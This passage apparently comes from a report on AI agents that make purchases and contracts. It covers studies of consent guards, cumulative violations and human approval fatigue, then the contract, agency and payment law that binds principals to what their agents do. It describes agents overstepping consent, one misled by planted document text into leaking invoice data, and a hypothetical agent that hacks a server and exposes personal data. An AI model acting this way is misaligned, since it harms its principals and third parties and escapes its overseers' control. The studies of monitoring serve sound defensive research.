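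With no guard, the agent exceeded the user's consent in 22 of 60 runs, or 37 per cent. With a guard that compared each action with the declared purpose, it did so in 20 runs, a difference of 3.3 percentage points that is well within chance. The last guard kept a tally and refused further disclosure once the total exceeded the agreed limit. With that guard, the agent did not exceed the user's consent in any of 60 runs.

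The tally blocked none of 60 harmless control runs and none of 60 runs of a version in which the agent had never exceeded its consent even without a guard, so its result didn't come from refusing everything. With only 60 runs in each group, the true rate of wrongful blocking could still be close to 5 per cent.

The zero failures under the guard built to enforce the limit mostly show that the software worked. The 20 failures under the purpose guard are more informative, because that guard also worked as designed and still missed a third of the runs. The 37 per cent rate is weak evidence about agents in general, because a second agent, built on Gemma-4, never exceeded its consent under any condition, and the task was synthetic.

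### Local and cumulative violations

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) draws a related distinction between local and cumulative violations. A reviewer can see a local violation in the proposed action itself, such as a payment to a supplier the principal has barred, but can see a cumulative violation only by connecting the action with earlier ones.

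In one example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Misleading text in a document leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a report, and the agent then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The tool and recipient are both approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file. This agent has been misled and is no longer faithful, but the same problem arises when a faithful agent asks to make the eleventh $490 purchase, because nothing in that request shows what is wrong with it.

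Hossain and colleagues also built a monitor that records where each file came from and what has happened so far. It caught 69 of 80 test cases with a cumulative violation (86 per cent), but only 16 (20 per cent) without the record of what had happened so far. The cases came from scripted tasks with complete logs. When part of the log was missing, the full monitor caught only 51.

The same group then tested 80 volunteers. Each judged twelve requests, half of which broke the user's instructions, on one of four approval screens. The table shows how often they approved.

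| What the screen showed | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The action, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

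Seeing the instructions and the log helped a good deal, but each decision took more than twice as long. Stating the combined effect may have helped further, but after statistical adjustment the estimate ranged from 19.7 points fewer forbidden approvals to 3.8 points more. Even on the best screen, people approved 22 of 80 cumulative violations. When a violation depended on a chain of several steps, people using either of the fuller screens approved 7 of 30.

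### Approvals that outlast the task

Per-step approval also weakens with use, because many agents save a person's approval and apply it to later actions. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Consent Outlives Context*, measured how quickly these saved approvals build up. Their measure is:

CHE(*h*) = Pr[ M(G*ₕ*, *a*) = allow | M(G₀, *a*) ≠ allow ]

G*ₕ* is the set of approvals saved after *h* ordinary tasks, and G₀, the set at the start, is empty. M is the agent's own rule for deciding whether an action *a* may go ahead without asking. The measure is the share of actions needing approval at the start that no longer need it. If 100 future actions would each have needed approval at the start and 84 can now go ahead without asking, the measure is 0.84.

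Zhang and colleagues took tasks from Terminal-Bench, a standard set of command-line jobs for agents. For each of four coding agents, they worked out which approvals would have been saved after up to 64 tasks, then applied that agent's matching rule to actions from other tasks.

| Agent | What a saved approval covers | Share no longer needing approval after 64 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Goose | Any use of the same tool | 100% |
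| Gemini CLI | Any command that starts with the same program | 84% |
| Codex | Any command with the same opening words | 12% |
| OpenCode | The exact command | 11% |

Goose reached 100 per cent after one task. Gemini CLI reached 12 per cent after one task and 44 per cent after two. The figures depend on both the matching rule and how similar the tasks are, which may be why Codex and OpenCode end up with such similar figures although one rule is nominally broader. An agent with more varied work would probably accumulate permissions more slowly.

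Each of these approvals may have been sensible when the person gave it, but together they can amount to a general permission that nobody considered as a whole. A narrow matching rule limits which actions the agent can repeat without asking, but not how often it repeats them. If someone approves a $40 order and the agent saves the approval for exactly that order, placing it every week costs $2,080 a year. Narrow approvals therefore still need a separate limit on the total.

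### Whether people who approve every step keep track

Pandey and colleagues rank ordinary approval at the bottom of their scale because they assume the reviewer sees only the current action. But reviewers can remember earlier actions, so an office manager who has already approved ten purchases may refuse the eleventh. The screen experiment can't test this, because its volunteers judged separate cases and had no earlier steps of their own to remember.

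*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an August 2026 study in which 34 Americans from outside the software industry approved or refused every action of a simulated assistant over a scripted day. Seven of the eighteen actions went beyond what the task required. Participants approved 96 of the 238 requests for these actions, or 40.3 per cent. Twelve participants let the assistant buy $12 travel insurance that the task had not called for, and eleven let it buy a $25 lounge pass.

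The sessions took about eleven minutes, so forgetting is unlikely to explain much of this. Some participants may have liked the idea of insurance, and the money was imaginary. The study tested whether people keep an agent to its assigned task, which is easier than keeping a running total.

Deciding in advance didn't help. A separate group of 35 people chose "allow", "ask" or "never" as standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day, and they approved two-thirds of the out-of-task requests that reached them. This group's blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of the people who reviewed every step, although Yan added some of its members after random assignment had ended.

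People who work with agents every day describe similar habits. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7 per cent said they read requests carefully, 33.6 per cent said they skim them and 20.6 per cent said they approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 people said they use the "Always Allow" button simply to make the prompts go away.

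These are people's own accounts, but records of decisions show a similar drift. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) tracked reviewers of agent-written code and found that their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points between the first and last tenth of their experience. The changes they reviewed had not become smaller, and approval of human-written code fell over the same period. Reviewers may have learned which agents to trust, so the higher approval rate doesn't by itself prove they were paying less attention.

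Careless approval also appears in reports of damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents that damaged someone's files. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to escape hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but didn't make clear what it would do to the files. The collection contains only cases that went wrong, so it can't show how risky automatic approval is.

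In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6 per cent said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully. That extra care goes to actions that look dangerous on their own, but a $490 purchase or a routine renewal usually doesn't look dangerous.

None of these studies tested how well people keep a running total, but someone who approves without reading is unlikely to know the total. An office manager who approves three purchases a month can probably remember them, but one who approves five contracts a week needs to check a list of prices and exit dates before each approval.

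## When an agent's act binds the person or firm behind it

A principal that has lost track of its agent's contracts still owes whatever each valid contract requires. A supplier that wants to enforce a contract made by software has to establish that the software could form a contract at all, and that the contract belongs to the firm the supplier is suing. American statutes settle the first point in a few lines. They leave most of the second to older law, which grew up around machines with fixed rules and people who act for others. (Lawyers use "agent" for a person who can bind someone else. Here such a person is a "human agent", and "agent" alone still means an AI system.)

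### Contracts that no person has read

The main American text is the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), or UETA, a model statute written by the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws for states to enact. Every state except New York has adopted it, as has the District of Columbia, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. UETA defines an "electronic agent" broadly, as any program that someone uses to start an action or respond to a message without a person reviewing what it does. This includes both an old stock-ordering system and a purchasing agent built on a language model.

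Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract with each other even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or looked at the terms. An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person, as when someone orders a book from a website that confirms the order automatically. The drafters wanted to rule out the argument that a contract fails because no human intended it when it was made. According to their official comment, the intention comes from the programming and use of the machine. A firm that sets an agent to keep its software licences current has therefore already supplied the intention behind each renewal.

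Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act only removes the objection that no person reviewed the deal. Ordinary contract law still governs the terms, and an automated deal can still be unenforceable because of fraud or because the parties never settled an essential term. Lack of human review would rarely be an issue with most current shopping agents, since the buyer approves each purchase.

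The federal counterpart is the U.S. Code's *Electronic Signatures in Global and National Commerce* chapter, usually called E-SIGN. Under 15 U.S.C. 7001(h), nobody can deny a contract legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to form it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". (Some commentary cites 7001(e), which concerns contracts that the parties can't store and reproduce accurately.) E-SIGN applies to interstate and foreign commerce, so it covers many deals in New York too. But subsection (h) contains no test for when an action is attributable.

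### Whose act it was

UETA section 9 comes closest to providing a test. An electronic record or signature is attributable to a person if it was that person's act, and the drafters' comment treats the acts of a person's human and electronic agents as the person's own. In the comment's example, someone programs a computer to order goods when stock data meets certain conditions. The computer's purchase order is attributable to that person, just as it would be if the person or an authorised employee had typed it.

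The reasoning is that an electronic agent is a tool, and whoever uses a tool is responsible for the results because the tool has no will of its own. The drafters assumed that such a tool could act only within its preset programming. In 1999, they also foresaw that artificial intelligence might produce programs that learn from experience and write new instructions for themselves, and they left courts to interpret the definition of an electronic agent accordingly. A language model that chooses a supplier by reading reviews easily fits that definition, but it fits the assumption about preset programming much less well.

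Attribution is mostly a matter of proof. A supplier may point to the buyer's account, its email domain or a signing key that only the buyer should hold. The buyer may answer with evidence of forgery or a break-in. Logs kept by the agent's software can help a user disprove an invented purchase, but they also make it hard to disown a real one. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, a review of the law on purchasing agents, describes logs as a way for companies to show that a user did authorise the agent.

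Section 9 also treats who is responsible for an act and what legal effect it has as separate questions. Once a message is attributed to a firm, its effect depends on the context, including any agreement between the parties, and on other law. A firm may have to accept that its agent sent a message but still be able to argue that the message was a request for a quotation.

Section 15 contains a less noticed rule about incoming messages. A firm has received an electronic record once the record enters a system that the firm uses for records of that type and can retrieve them from, in a form the system can process, even if no individual is aware of it. If a vendor sends a notice of new prices to the address from which the agent handles renewals, the firm has received the notice even if no employee ever opens that mailbox. The effect of receipt depends on the contract, but a firm that delegates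 its correspondence to an agent can be on notice of information that none of its employees know.

### The international model law and English law

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 and published it with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL, 2025). It has legal force only where a country enacts it. Unlike UETA, it was written with AI in mind, and it expressly covers "non-deterministic" systems, which can give different outputs for the same input.

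Article 5 has much the same effect as section 14. Article 7 goes further than the American texts on attribution. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing an action, that procedure governs. Otherwise the action is attributed to the person who uses the system to take it. UNCITRAL's guide describes this person as the one with the strongest link to the action. Relevant facts include who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The person need not know about the system's individual operations, and a surprising outcome is not by itself a reason to deny attribution.

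A bakery that rents its purchasing agent from a software company would therefore normally be treated as the party placing a flour order, even though the software company runs the system. The mill can seek payment from the bakery, and the model law does not stop the bakery from pursuing any claim it has against the software company.

UNCITRAL's starting point is that a business using an automated system bears the risk of what the system produces. Article 8, an optional provision, softens this. The other party may not rely on an automated action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. If a bakery with two ovens suddenly orders four hundred tonnes of flour from a mill that has supplied it for years, the bakery could fairly argue that both conditions are met, but it could not if it had ordered only two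 tonnes more than it needs.

England has no equivalent of section 14, but its courts have long accepted contracts made through machines. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), a dispute over the small print on a car-park ticket, Lord Denning said that the owner of an automatic machine makes an offer by holding it out as ready to take money, and the customer accepts by putting the money in, so no attendant has to agree. English courts also judge agreement objectively, by how a party's words and conduct would appear to a reasonable person on the other side, so a private change of mind usually makes no difference.

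In 2021 the Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises the government on law reform, concluded that existing contract law could accommodate "smart legal contracts", in which software performs some or all of the obligations, without a wholesale new statute. Much of that work concerned programs that do the same thing every time, as did the Singapore case of *Quoine v B2C2*, where the court looked to the programmer's state of mind. Applying the same principles to an agent that composes its own offers is reasonable, but it extends them beyond the kind of program these sources mainly considered.

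### Two routes to the same debt

The tool approach treats an order as the firm's own act, much as if the firm had sent it by fax. The law of agency explains differently why one party's act can bind another, and it distinguishes two kinds of authority.

A human agent has actual authority if, given what the principal has said and done, the agent reasonably believes that the principal wants the act done. Apparent authority exists if the counterparty reasonably believes that the agent may act for the principal, and that belief can be traced to the principal's own words or conduct. An employee whom the firm has secretly forbidden to buy anything may therefore still have the power to bind it.

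Strictly, software can't be an agent in this sense because it isn't a person. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. UNCITRAL's guide likewise calls automated systems tools with no independent will, but it leaves the law of agency in place, which matters when an employee operates an AI agent. If a junior buyer connects a purchasing agent to the company's supplier accounts, a dispute may depend on whether the buyer had authority to do so, and the ordinary rules of agency apply directly to the buyer.

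The choice of route matters most when an agent exceeds its instructions. Suppose a hotel's agent, set up to order linen, agrees to sell the hotel's car park. Under agency law, the hotel can argue that it never authorised the sale and never led the purchaser to believe it had. If the law treats the agent as only a tool, there is no authority for it to exceed, so the sale looks like the hotel's own act and the hotel has to rely on the law of mistake or on a rule like article 8. A court would probably release the hotel either way, but the argument would differ, and the burden of proof might too.

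When an agent follows its principal's instructions, the principal is bound under both routes. An order within those instructions has actual authority behind it, and it is also what the principal intended the tool to produce. The more closely an agent follows its instructions, the weaker any defence based on a lack of authority.

### A procurement director with a private limit

Suppose a hotel group gives its agent an email account and the signature "Procurement Director". The agent may spend up to $20,000 on an order, and the finance department caps its total spending at $100,000 a quarter. Over six weeks, the agent places six orders of $19,000 with six suppliers, for goods such as linen and crockery. Each order is within the $20,000 limit, but together they come to $114,000. The group now wants to get out of the sixth order, which took the total over the cap.

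The group's position depends on whether it told the agent about the $100,000 cap. If the cap appeared only in the finance department's budget, nothing the agent had received made the sixth order improper. The agent therefore had the equivalent of actual authority to place it, and the group is bound.

Suppose instead that the cap was in the agent's instructions and the agent lost count. Because the agent exceeded its instructions, the supplier has to rely on apparent authority. The title helps, because a supplier who gets an order for $19,000 of towels from a hotel's procurement director has no obvious reason to doubt it. Lord Denning used a very similar example in *Hely-Hutchinson v Brayhead* (1967). A board tells its managing director not to order goods worth more than £500 without its approval. The limit restricts his actual authority, but the company is still bound to outsiders who don't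 know about it.

The group can protect itself by telling suppliers about its limits. The Future of Privacy Forum describes payment protocols that can communicate the limits of an agent's authority to third parties. This works well for a limit on each order, because the supplier can check its invoice against the limit. It works less well for a limit on total spending, because a supplier who knows about the $100,000 cap, but not about the $95,000 already spent, can't tell that a $19,000 order is too large.

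| What the hotel group did with the $100,000 cap | Authority for the sixth order | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Kept it in the finance department's budget | Actual | Bound |
| Put it in the agent's instructions but told no supplier | Apparent, because of the title | Bound |
| Told suppliers the cap but not the amount already spent | Open to dispute | Depends on whether a reasonable supplier would have asked |
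| Told suppliers the cap and the amount already spent | None | Probably not bound |

The table assumes that courts would treat the agent much as they treat a human procurement director. The tool approach would give the supplier the same result in the first two rows more easily, because the order would be the group's own act and a private limit would not change how it looked to the supplier. In the last row, the supplier would know that the group did not intend the order, which is a familiar ground for refusing to enforce a contract.

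Apparent authority has to come from the principal, so a human clerk can't acquire it by claiming to be a director. Here the hotel group chose the agent's title, so that appearance of authority came from the group. The rule is harder to apply if a language model describes itself as "authorised to finalise this purchase" without anyone having told it to. The supplier would argue that the group is responsible for what the agent writes because it let the agent write freely from a company address. The group would reply that the agent, like the clerk, was making a claim about itself. Neither the American statutes nor the model law directly resolves this dispute.

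The group also has less recourse against an agent than against a person. It could dismiss a human director who ignored the cap, or sue them for the loss. An agent has no salary or assets, so the group could only claim against whoever supplied the software, and suppliers' terms often disclaim responsibility for transactions. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that a disclaimer putting all responsibility on the user might be unenforceable as unconscionable. That would help the group recover some of its loss, but the group would still be bound by the towel order.

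### A promise from a chatbot

The best-known case about information a company's software gave a customer is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), in which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided a dispute over a discount for people travelling after a death in the family.

On the day his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that a customer who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the reply linked to a page that said the discount did not apply once travel was complete. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at the ordinary price and applied for the discount within a week. Air Canada refused, though a representative conceded in an email that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

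The airline told the tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, remarked that this in effect made the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Many accounts, including The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?*, attribute that phrase to the airline, but it is Rivers's summary of the airline's argument. He rejected the argument, holding that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. He also held that customers had no duty to check one page against another.

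The legal ground was negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements. The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, its statement was misleading, it had been careless in making the statement, Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and the reliance caused a loss. The award was 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages and 812.02 with interest and fees. (The decision's own line items give a difference of $670.88, so two arithmetical slips of $10 seem to have cost Moffatt $20.)

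The decision is a weak precedent. It is a small-claims ruling on written submissions, with Moffatt unrepresented and an employee appearing for the airline. Air Canada did not file the contract terms it wanted to rely on or explain how the chatbot worked, so Rivers had no occasion to consider whether generated text differs from a fixed web page. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to fellow legal academics, Hedley (2024) called the ruling a "low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Sookman (2024) treats it as a small step from earlier rulings on pre-programmed tools.

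The Air Canada case also concerned a false statement. If a shop approves a refund, its support agent promises it to a customer, and the shop later withdraws it, the agent has made no false statement, so the shop's position differs from Air Canada's. The customer would have to show that the promise was part of a contract, or rely on rules that protect people who act on a promise. Those rules vary by country and are generally stronger in the United States than in England.

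The sum at stake was small because the case involved only one customer. If the chatbot had given the same answer to a thousand people in Moffatt's position, and each could prove they had relied on it, the damages would total about $650,000 before interest and fees.

### Whether agency law fits

Scholars agree more about who should be bound than about how well the rest of agency law works for software. In *Responsible AI Agents* (2025), the law professor Deven Desai and the computer scientist Mark Riedl argue that people remain responsible for what AI agents do and that the law should not make agents legal persons. They think developers can use the way programs interact to prevent unwanted actions, and that this may work better than the rules for human agents.

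A second paper by the same pair, *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), compares law and computer science more closely. No instruction covers every case, so the law gives agents implied authority, the power to do what an instruction reasonably requires. Riedl and Desai see a parallel in computer scientists' work on getting AI systems to pursue what people want when the stated goal is incomplete. But they find computer scientists have paid much less attention to loyalty and to the third parties who deal with an agent. Apparent authority exists for the benefit of those third parties, so the gap matters for commitments.

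Noam Kolt, in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), also uses agency law to identify the problems, such as an agent that knows more than its principal or has wide discretion, but he is more doubtful about the remedies. Principals control human agents through incentives, monitoring and the threat of enforcement, which may not work on AI systems that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale.

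These positions are compatible, because agency law can make clear who owes the money and still do little to limit the amount. Its rules presuppose a principal who can supervise the agent. Kolt doubts that principals can, and the reviewers who approved requests without reading them carefully are some evidence for that doubt.

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority convened a working group of lawyers, academics and officials on liability for AI agents, and IMDA (2026) summarised their discussions from March to May. The paper leaves open who should bear the loss when an agent departs from its instructions or acts unexpectedly despite safeguards. It covers only civil liability and makes no specific policy recommendations, as Rahmat Lim & Partners' *IMDA issues discussion paper on legal responsibility for AI agents* notes.

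The Business Times article, by the technology chief of Singapore's government technology agency, gives an example in which liability is hard to assign. A user tells a personal assistant to enrol her in a class at midnight. The server holding her data is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks into it and exposes other people's personal information. The usual questions in a negligence claim are difficult to answer here. The company that built the model had no dealings with the people whose data leaked. Hardly anyone could have foreseen a cyberattack from an instruction to book a class, and the cause might lie in the model, the deploying company's safeguards or the instruction. Making one party pay regardless of fault would avoid these questions, but it could also weaken the incentive to test agents properly.

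Almost none of that difficulty applies to the class booking. If the agent had simply enrolled the user and agreed to a year's fees, the school would have a contract with an identifiable customer who had asked for it. The law on liability to strangers when an agent goes wrong is unsettled, but when an agent does as instructed, liability to the counterparty is close to ordinary contract law. EconoTimes' *Singapore Advisory Flags Legal Risks as Personal AI Agents Act* reports that Singapore's agencies warned the public on 6 November that users may be liable for what their personal agents do, depending on the circumstances and the law.

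### Each contract on its own

After 100 working days, the firm whose agent signed a software contract every working day had 90 contracts it could no longer cancel, with about $852,000 still to pay. Suppose it stops paying and one vendor sues. The vendor needs to show a valid contract and a link to the firm. Under section 14 the lack of human review is no defence, and under section 9 the agent's signature counts as the firm's. The other 89 contracts are irrelevant to that claim. The firm may truthfully say that nobody there ever agreed to owe $852,000, but each vendor would be suing only for the amount owed under its own contract.

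Article 8 of the model law would not change this. The firm could reasonably have expected each signature, since it had asked for one every day. Each vendor had no reason to think otherwise, because it saw one customer buying one product at the listed price. The firm might have a stronger argument if one vendor had sold it all hundred contracts. That vendor would know the total, and a hundred subscriptions for an office of twelve might put it on notice that something was wrong. When the purchases are spread over many sellers, none of them knows the total. Insolvency law does consider a debtor's obligations together, but it applies when the debtor can't pay.

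Earlier transactions can matter in a dispute over a later one, often to the principal's disadvantage. The UETA drafters note that an established course of dealing may help to show whose act a record was. Paying for earlier orders can similarly suggest that the agent had authority. If the hotel group's agent exceeds its limit in five orders from the same linen supplier, and the accounts department pays all five invoices without comment, the supplier has good reason to believe that the sixth order is authorised too. A principal that finds an order outside the agent's limits should therefore promptly tell the supplier, even if it decides to keep the goods and pay.

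## Legal and financial ways out of a commitment, and when they expire

A principal bound by its agent's purchase may still have a way out. Some buyers can correct an error or cancel because they changed their minds, courts occasionally set a contract aside for mistake, banks refund certain payments, and a seller may agree to release the buyer. But most of these options require something to have gone wrong with the purchase, which is usually not the case when the agent is faithful. Several are also available only to consumers.

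### Correcting an error under section 10

UETA section 10 lets people avoid the effect of an error they make while dealing with someone else's software, if the software gave them no opportunity to prevent or correct it. In the drafters' example of such an error, a buyer who means to order 100 widgets types 1,000 and sends the order before noticing.

After learning of the error, the buyer must promptly tell the seller about it, make clear that the order was unintended, and take reasonable steps to return the goods, or destroy them if the seller prefers. There is no fixed number of days, and what counts as prompt depends partly on how easily the buyer can reach the seller. The buyer must also not have used the goods or benefited from them. Someone who orders a market report by mistake and can already read it probably can't cancel the order this way, because they can't return access to information.

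Few purchases by agents meet these conditions. A shop that shows a confirmation screen has given the buyer a chance to correct the order. The section also protects only individuals, and the Arizona Legislature's *Effect of change or error* requires an error "made by the individual". If the buyer's own agent makes the error, the drafters treat it as a system error and leave it to the general law of mistake. Nevada's version, in Public.Law's *Effect of change or error*, protects a "natural person" but does not say who must have made the error, so a consumer there, though not a company, could argue that it covers an agent's error.

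Companies have one way out under section 10. If two parties agree on a procedure for detecting errors and only one follows it, that party can escape the effect of an error that the other would have caught by following it. A bakery and a mill might agree that their agents will each check an order against the usual quantity before confirming it. The check would flag an order for four hundred tonnes of flour, but it would pass a hundred orders that were each correct, whatever their total.

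### Fourteen days to change one's mind

The European Union's Consumer Rights Directive, as amended, generally lets consumers who buy online withdraw within 14 days without giving a reason (EUR-Lex, 2022). For services and downloads, the period starts when the parties make the contract. For goods, it starts on delivery. If the trader never explained the right, the consumer has another 12 months.

A withdrawal notice counts if the consumer sends it before the deadline, but the consumer must be able to prove when they sent it. Since 19 June 2026, traders who sell to consumers through websites or apps have had to provide an online withdrawal function, according to De Smedt's *New EU rules on withdrawing from online contracts*. The function must be labelled "withdraw from contract here" or something equally clear, according to the text on EU Monitor. An agent that can place an order can probably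 use this function too, if someone tells it to before the deadline.

Withdrawal is cheap but not always free. The trader refunds the price and standard delivery. The consumer usually pays to return the goods, and also pays for any value the goods lost through handling beyond ordinary inspection. Consumers who asked for a service to start immediately pay for the part already provided. For example, withdrawing after ten days from a service costing €365 a year would cost €10.

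The exceptions cover many things that people might ask an agent to arrange. Consumers can't withdraw from purchases of custom-made or perishable goods, or from downloads if they agreed to an immediate start and acknowledged that they would lose the right to withdraw. They also can't withdraw from catering, car hire, holiday accommodation or leisure services booked for a specific date. If an agent books a caterer for a family's wedding party, the family has no right to withdraw, even an hour later.

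The directive also requires a trader to ensure that the consumer, when ordering, explicitly acknowledges the duty to pay, normally through a clearly labelled button. Otherwise the consumer is not bound by the order. It isn't clear whether an agent's click on that button counts as the consumer's acknowledgement. A trader that takes orders from agents through an interface with no such label runs a greater risk, because the consumer could argue that the order never became binding.

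Businesses buying for their own trade have none of these rights. The United States has no general equivalent for online purchases, even for consumers.

### When a mistake undoes a contract

Businesses can use the law of mistake to get out of a contract. It has no short fixed deadline, but its conditions are strict. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal distinguished two forms of unilateral mistake, where only one party is wrong. At common law, the contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew of the mistake. In equity, a court can set the contract aside if the other party should have known of the mistake and acted unconscionably. American courts also consider whether the other party had reason to know of the mistake and whether the mistaken party had taken on the risk.

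A mistake about the circumstances of a deal is usually not enough to get out of it. In *Statoil v Louis Dreyfus* (2008), an English case that the Singapore judges discuss, a company settled a claim for shipping delays after its employee used the wrong date for the end of unloading. The other side's employee noticed and kept quiet. The settlement still stood, because the date was not one of its terms.

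A firm that has lost track of its agent's purchases has a similar problem. Suppose its manager approves a hundredth software contract, believing the firm has only ten. The manager knows the price and length of this contract and is wrong only about what else the firm owes. The vendor doesn't know what else the firm owes either, so the firm's case is weaker than the one that failed in *Statoil*.

### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market price

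The *Quoine* case shows how courts may handle contracts made by programs when something has plainly gone wrong. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore. Its own software, the Quoter Program, did about 98 per cent of the exchange's market-making, which means keeping offers to buy and sell available for others to accept. On 13 April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but did not update the Quoter Program to match. The program lost access to prices on other exchanges and stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin. The remaining orders ran out over the next six days.

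The trading firm B2C2 used software that set its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. The software's designer, Maxime Boonen, had foreseen that there might sometimes be too few orders, so he gave the program a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether so that it could keep running. The market rate at the time was about 0.04 bitcoin.

On 19 April, the shortage of orders led the exchange's software to calculate that two customers who had borrowed ether no longer had enough collateral. To repay their loans, the software automatically began buying ether at the best available price. B2C2's fallback offers were soon the cheapest left. In thirteen trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoin. At the market price, it would have received about 12 bitcoin.

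Boonen saw the trades the next morning and emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine decided the prices were highly abnormal, cancelled the trades and returned the coins to their original accounts. B2C2 sued because a filled order was "irreversible" under Quoine's terms.

Quoine argued that a risk statement on its website allowed it to cancel trades made at an "aberrant value". The Singapore Court of Appeal held that the statement was not part of the contract, because Quoine had posted it without telling users that the terms had changed. Even if it had been part of the contract, it covered only prices that the system had got wrong, and B2C2's program was written to quote these prices. The judges also refused to read in an unwritten right to cancel, because it would have contradicted the express term.

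The court also rejected the defence of mistake, by four judges to one. The two customers had misunderstood how the exchange would operate, but not the terms of the trades, and B2C2 had not known of their mistake. Both sides' programs were deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), so the majority looked at what Boonen knew from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. The result might have been different if he had known that only a mistaken party would ever accept his fallback price and had set out to profit from that. The trial judge had found that he mainly wanted to keep the program running and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened.

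The trial judge had declined to make Quoine hand over the bitcoin, because its price had since risen so much that this would cause substantial hardship. He left damages for a later hearing. Quoine's reversal therefore stood in its database, but Quoine was liable for having made it. The trades would qualify as reversible under the formal definition, since Quoine could restore every balance exactly, even though doing so broke a contract.

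Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords". He would have asked whether any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have seen a fundamental error. B2C2 had recognized the error immediately, and nobody had suggested that reversing the trades would harm it or anyone else. His test would also be easier to apply to an agent built on a language model. The majority's reasoning was about deterministic programs, and it is unclear whose knowledge would count under the majority's approach if an agent composed its own offers. But neither approach would release a firm from ordinary software contracts at list price.

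### Getting a payment back

American law has separate rules for different kinds of payment. Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts, including debit card payments. Regulation Z covers credit cards. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which the states have enacted, covers commercial payment orders such as a company's wire transfers. All three mainly protect payers against payments they didn't authorise.

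Under Regulation E, a federal rule, a consumer who reports a lost or stolen card within two business days of learning of the loss is liable for at most $50. After that, the limit is $500. In an example from the CFPB, the federal regulator for consumer finance, a card is stolen on Monday, and the owner learns of the theft that day but doesn't report it until Friday. If the thief takes $100 on Tuesday and $600 on Thursday, the owner is liable for $50 of the first transfer and $450 of the second. A consumer who doesn't report an unauthorized transfer within 60 days after the bank sends the statement listing it can be liable for everything taken after those 60 days.

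These limits apply only to unauthorised transfers. Bankers Compliance's *Electronic Fund Transfers* defines these as transfers that someone else makes without actual authority and that don't benefit the consumer. A thief's transfer with stolen login details qualifies, according to the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*. A transfer by someone the consumer gave the card or code to doesn't qualify, unless the consumer has told the bank that this person is no longer authorised. The regulator's official commentary applies the same rule when that person exceeds the authority given.

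If courts treat an AI agent like a person who was given the consumer's card details, the consumer will be liable for purchases it makes before they notify the bank, even ones they forbade. This remains uncertain because an agent is not a person. A purchase that the consumer asked for is authorised on any reading of the rules. The consumer can stop a future recurring transfer by telling the bank at least three business days ahead, but the seller can still claim the debt if the contract is valid.

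Regulation Z also limits liability for unauthorised credit card use to $50, but its definition of unauthorised is narrower because it excludes use with apparent authority. A cardholder who made an agent look authorised might therefore be liable for purchases the agent made outside its instructions. Cardholders can also dispute billing errors, such as a wrong amount or goods that never arrived, by writing to the card issuer within 60 days of the first statement that shows the error. If goods are defective, cardholders who have tried to settle the matter with the seller can sometimes withhold what they still owe for the purchase. This right generally covers only purchases that cost more than $50 and took place in the cardholder's state or within 100 miles of home.

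The rights over billing errors and defective goods don't cover business credit. The $50 limit applies to business cards, but a firm with ten or more employee cards can agree with the issuer to give it up. Card networks have their own dispute rules, which a later section covers.

Under Article 4A, a firm is bound by a payment order it authorised. It can also be bound by an unauthorised order if the bank acted in good faith and the order passed a commercially reasonable security procedure that the firm and the bank had agreed on. An agent that holds the firm's credentials will always pass this procedure.

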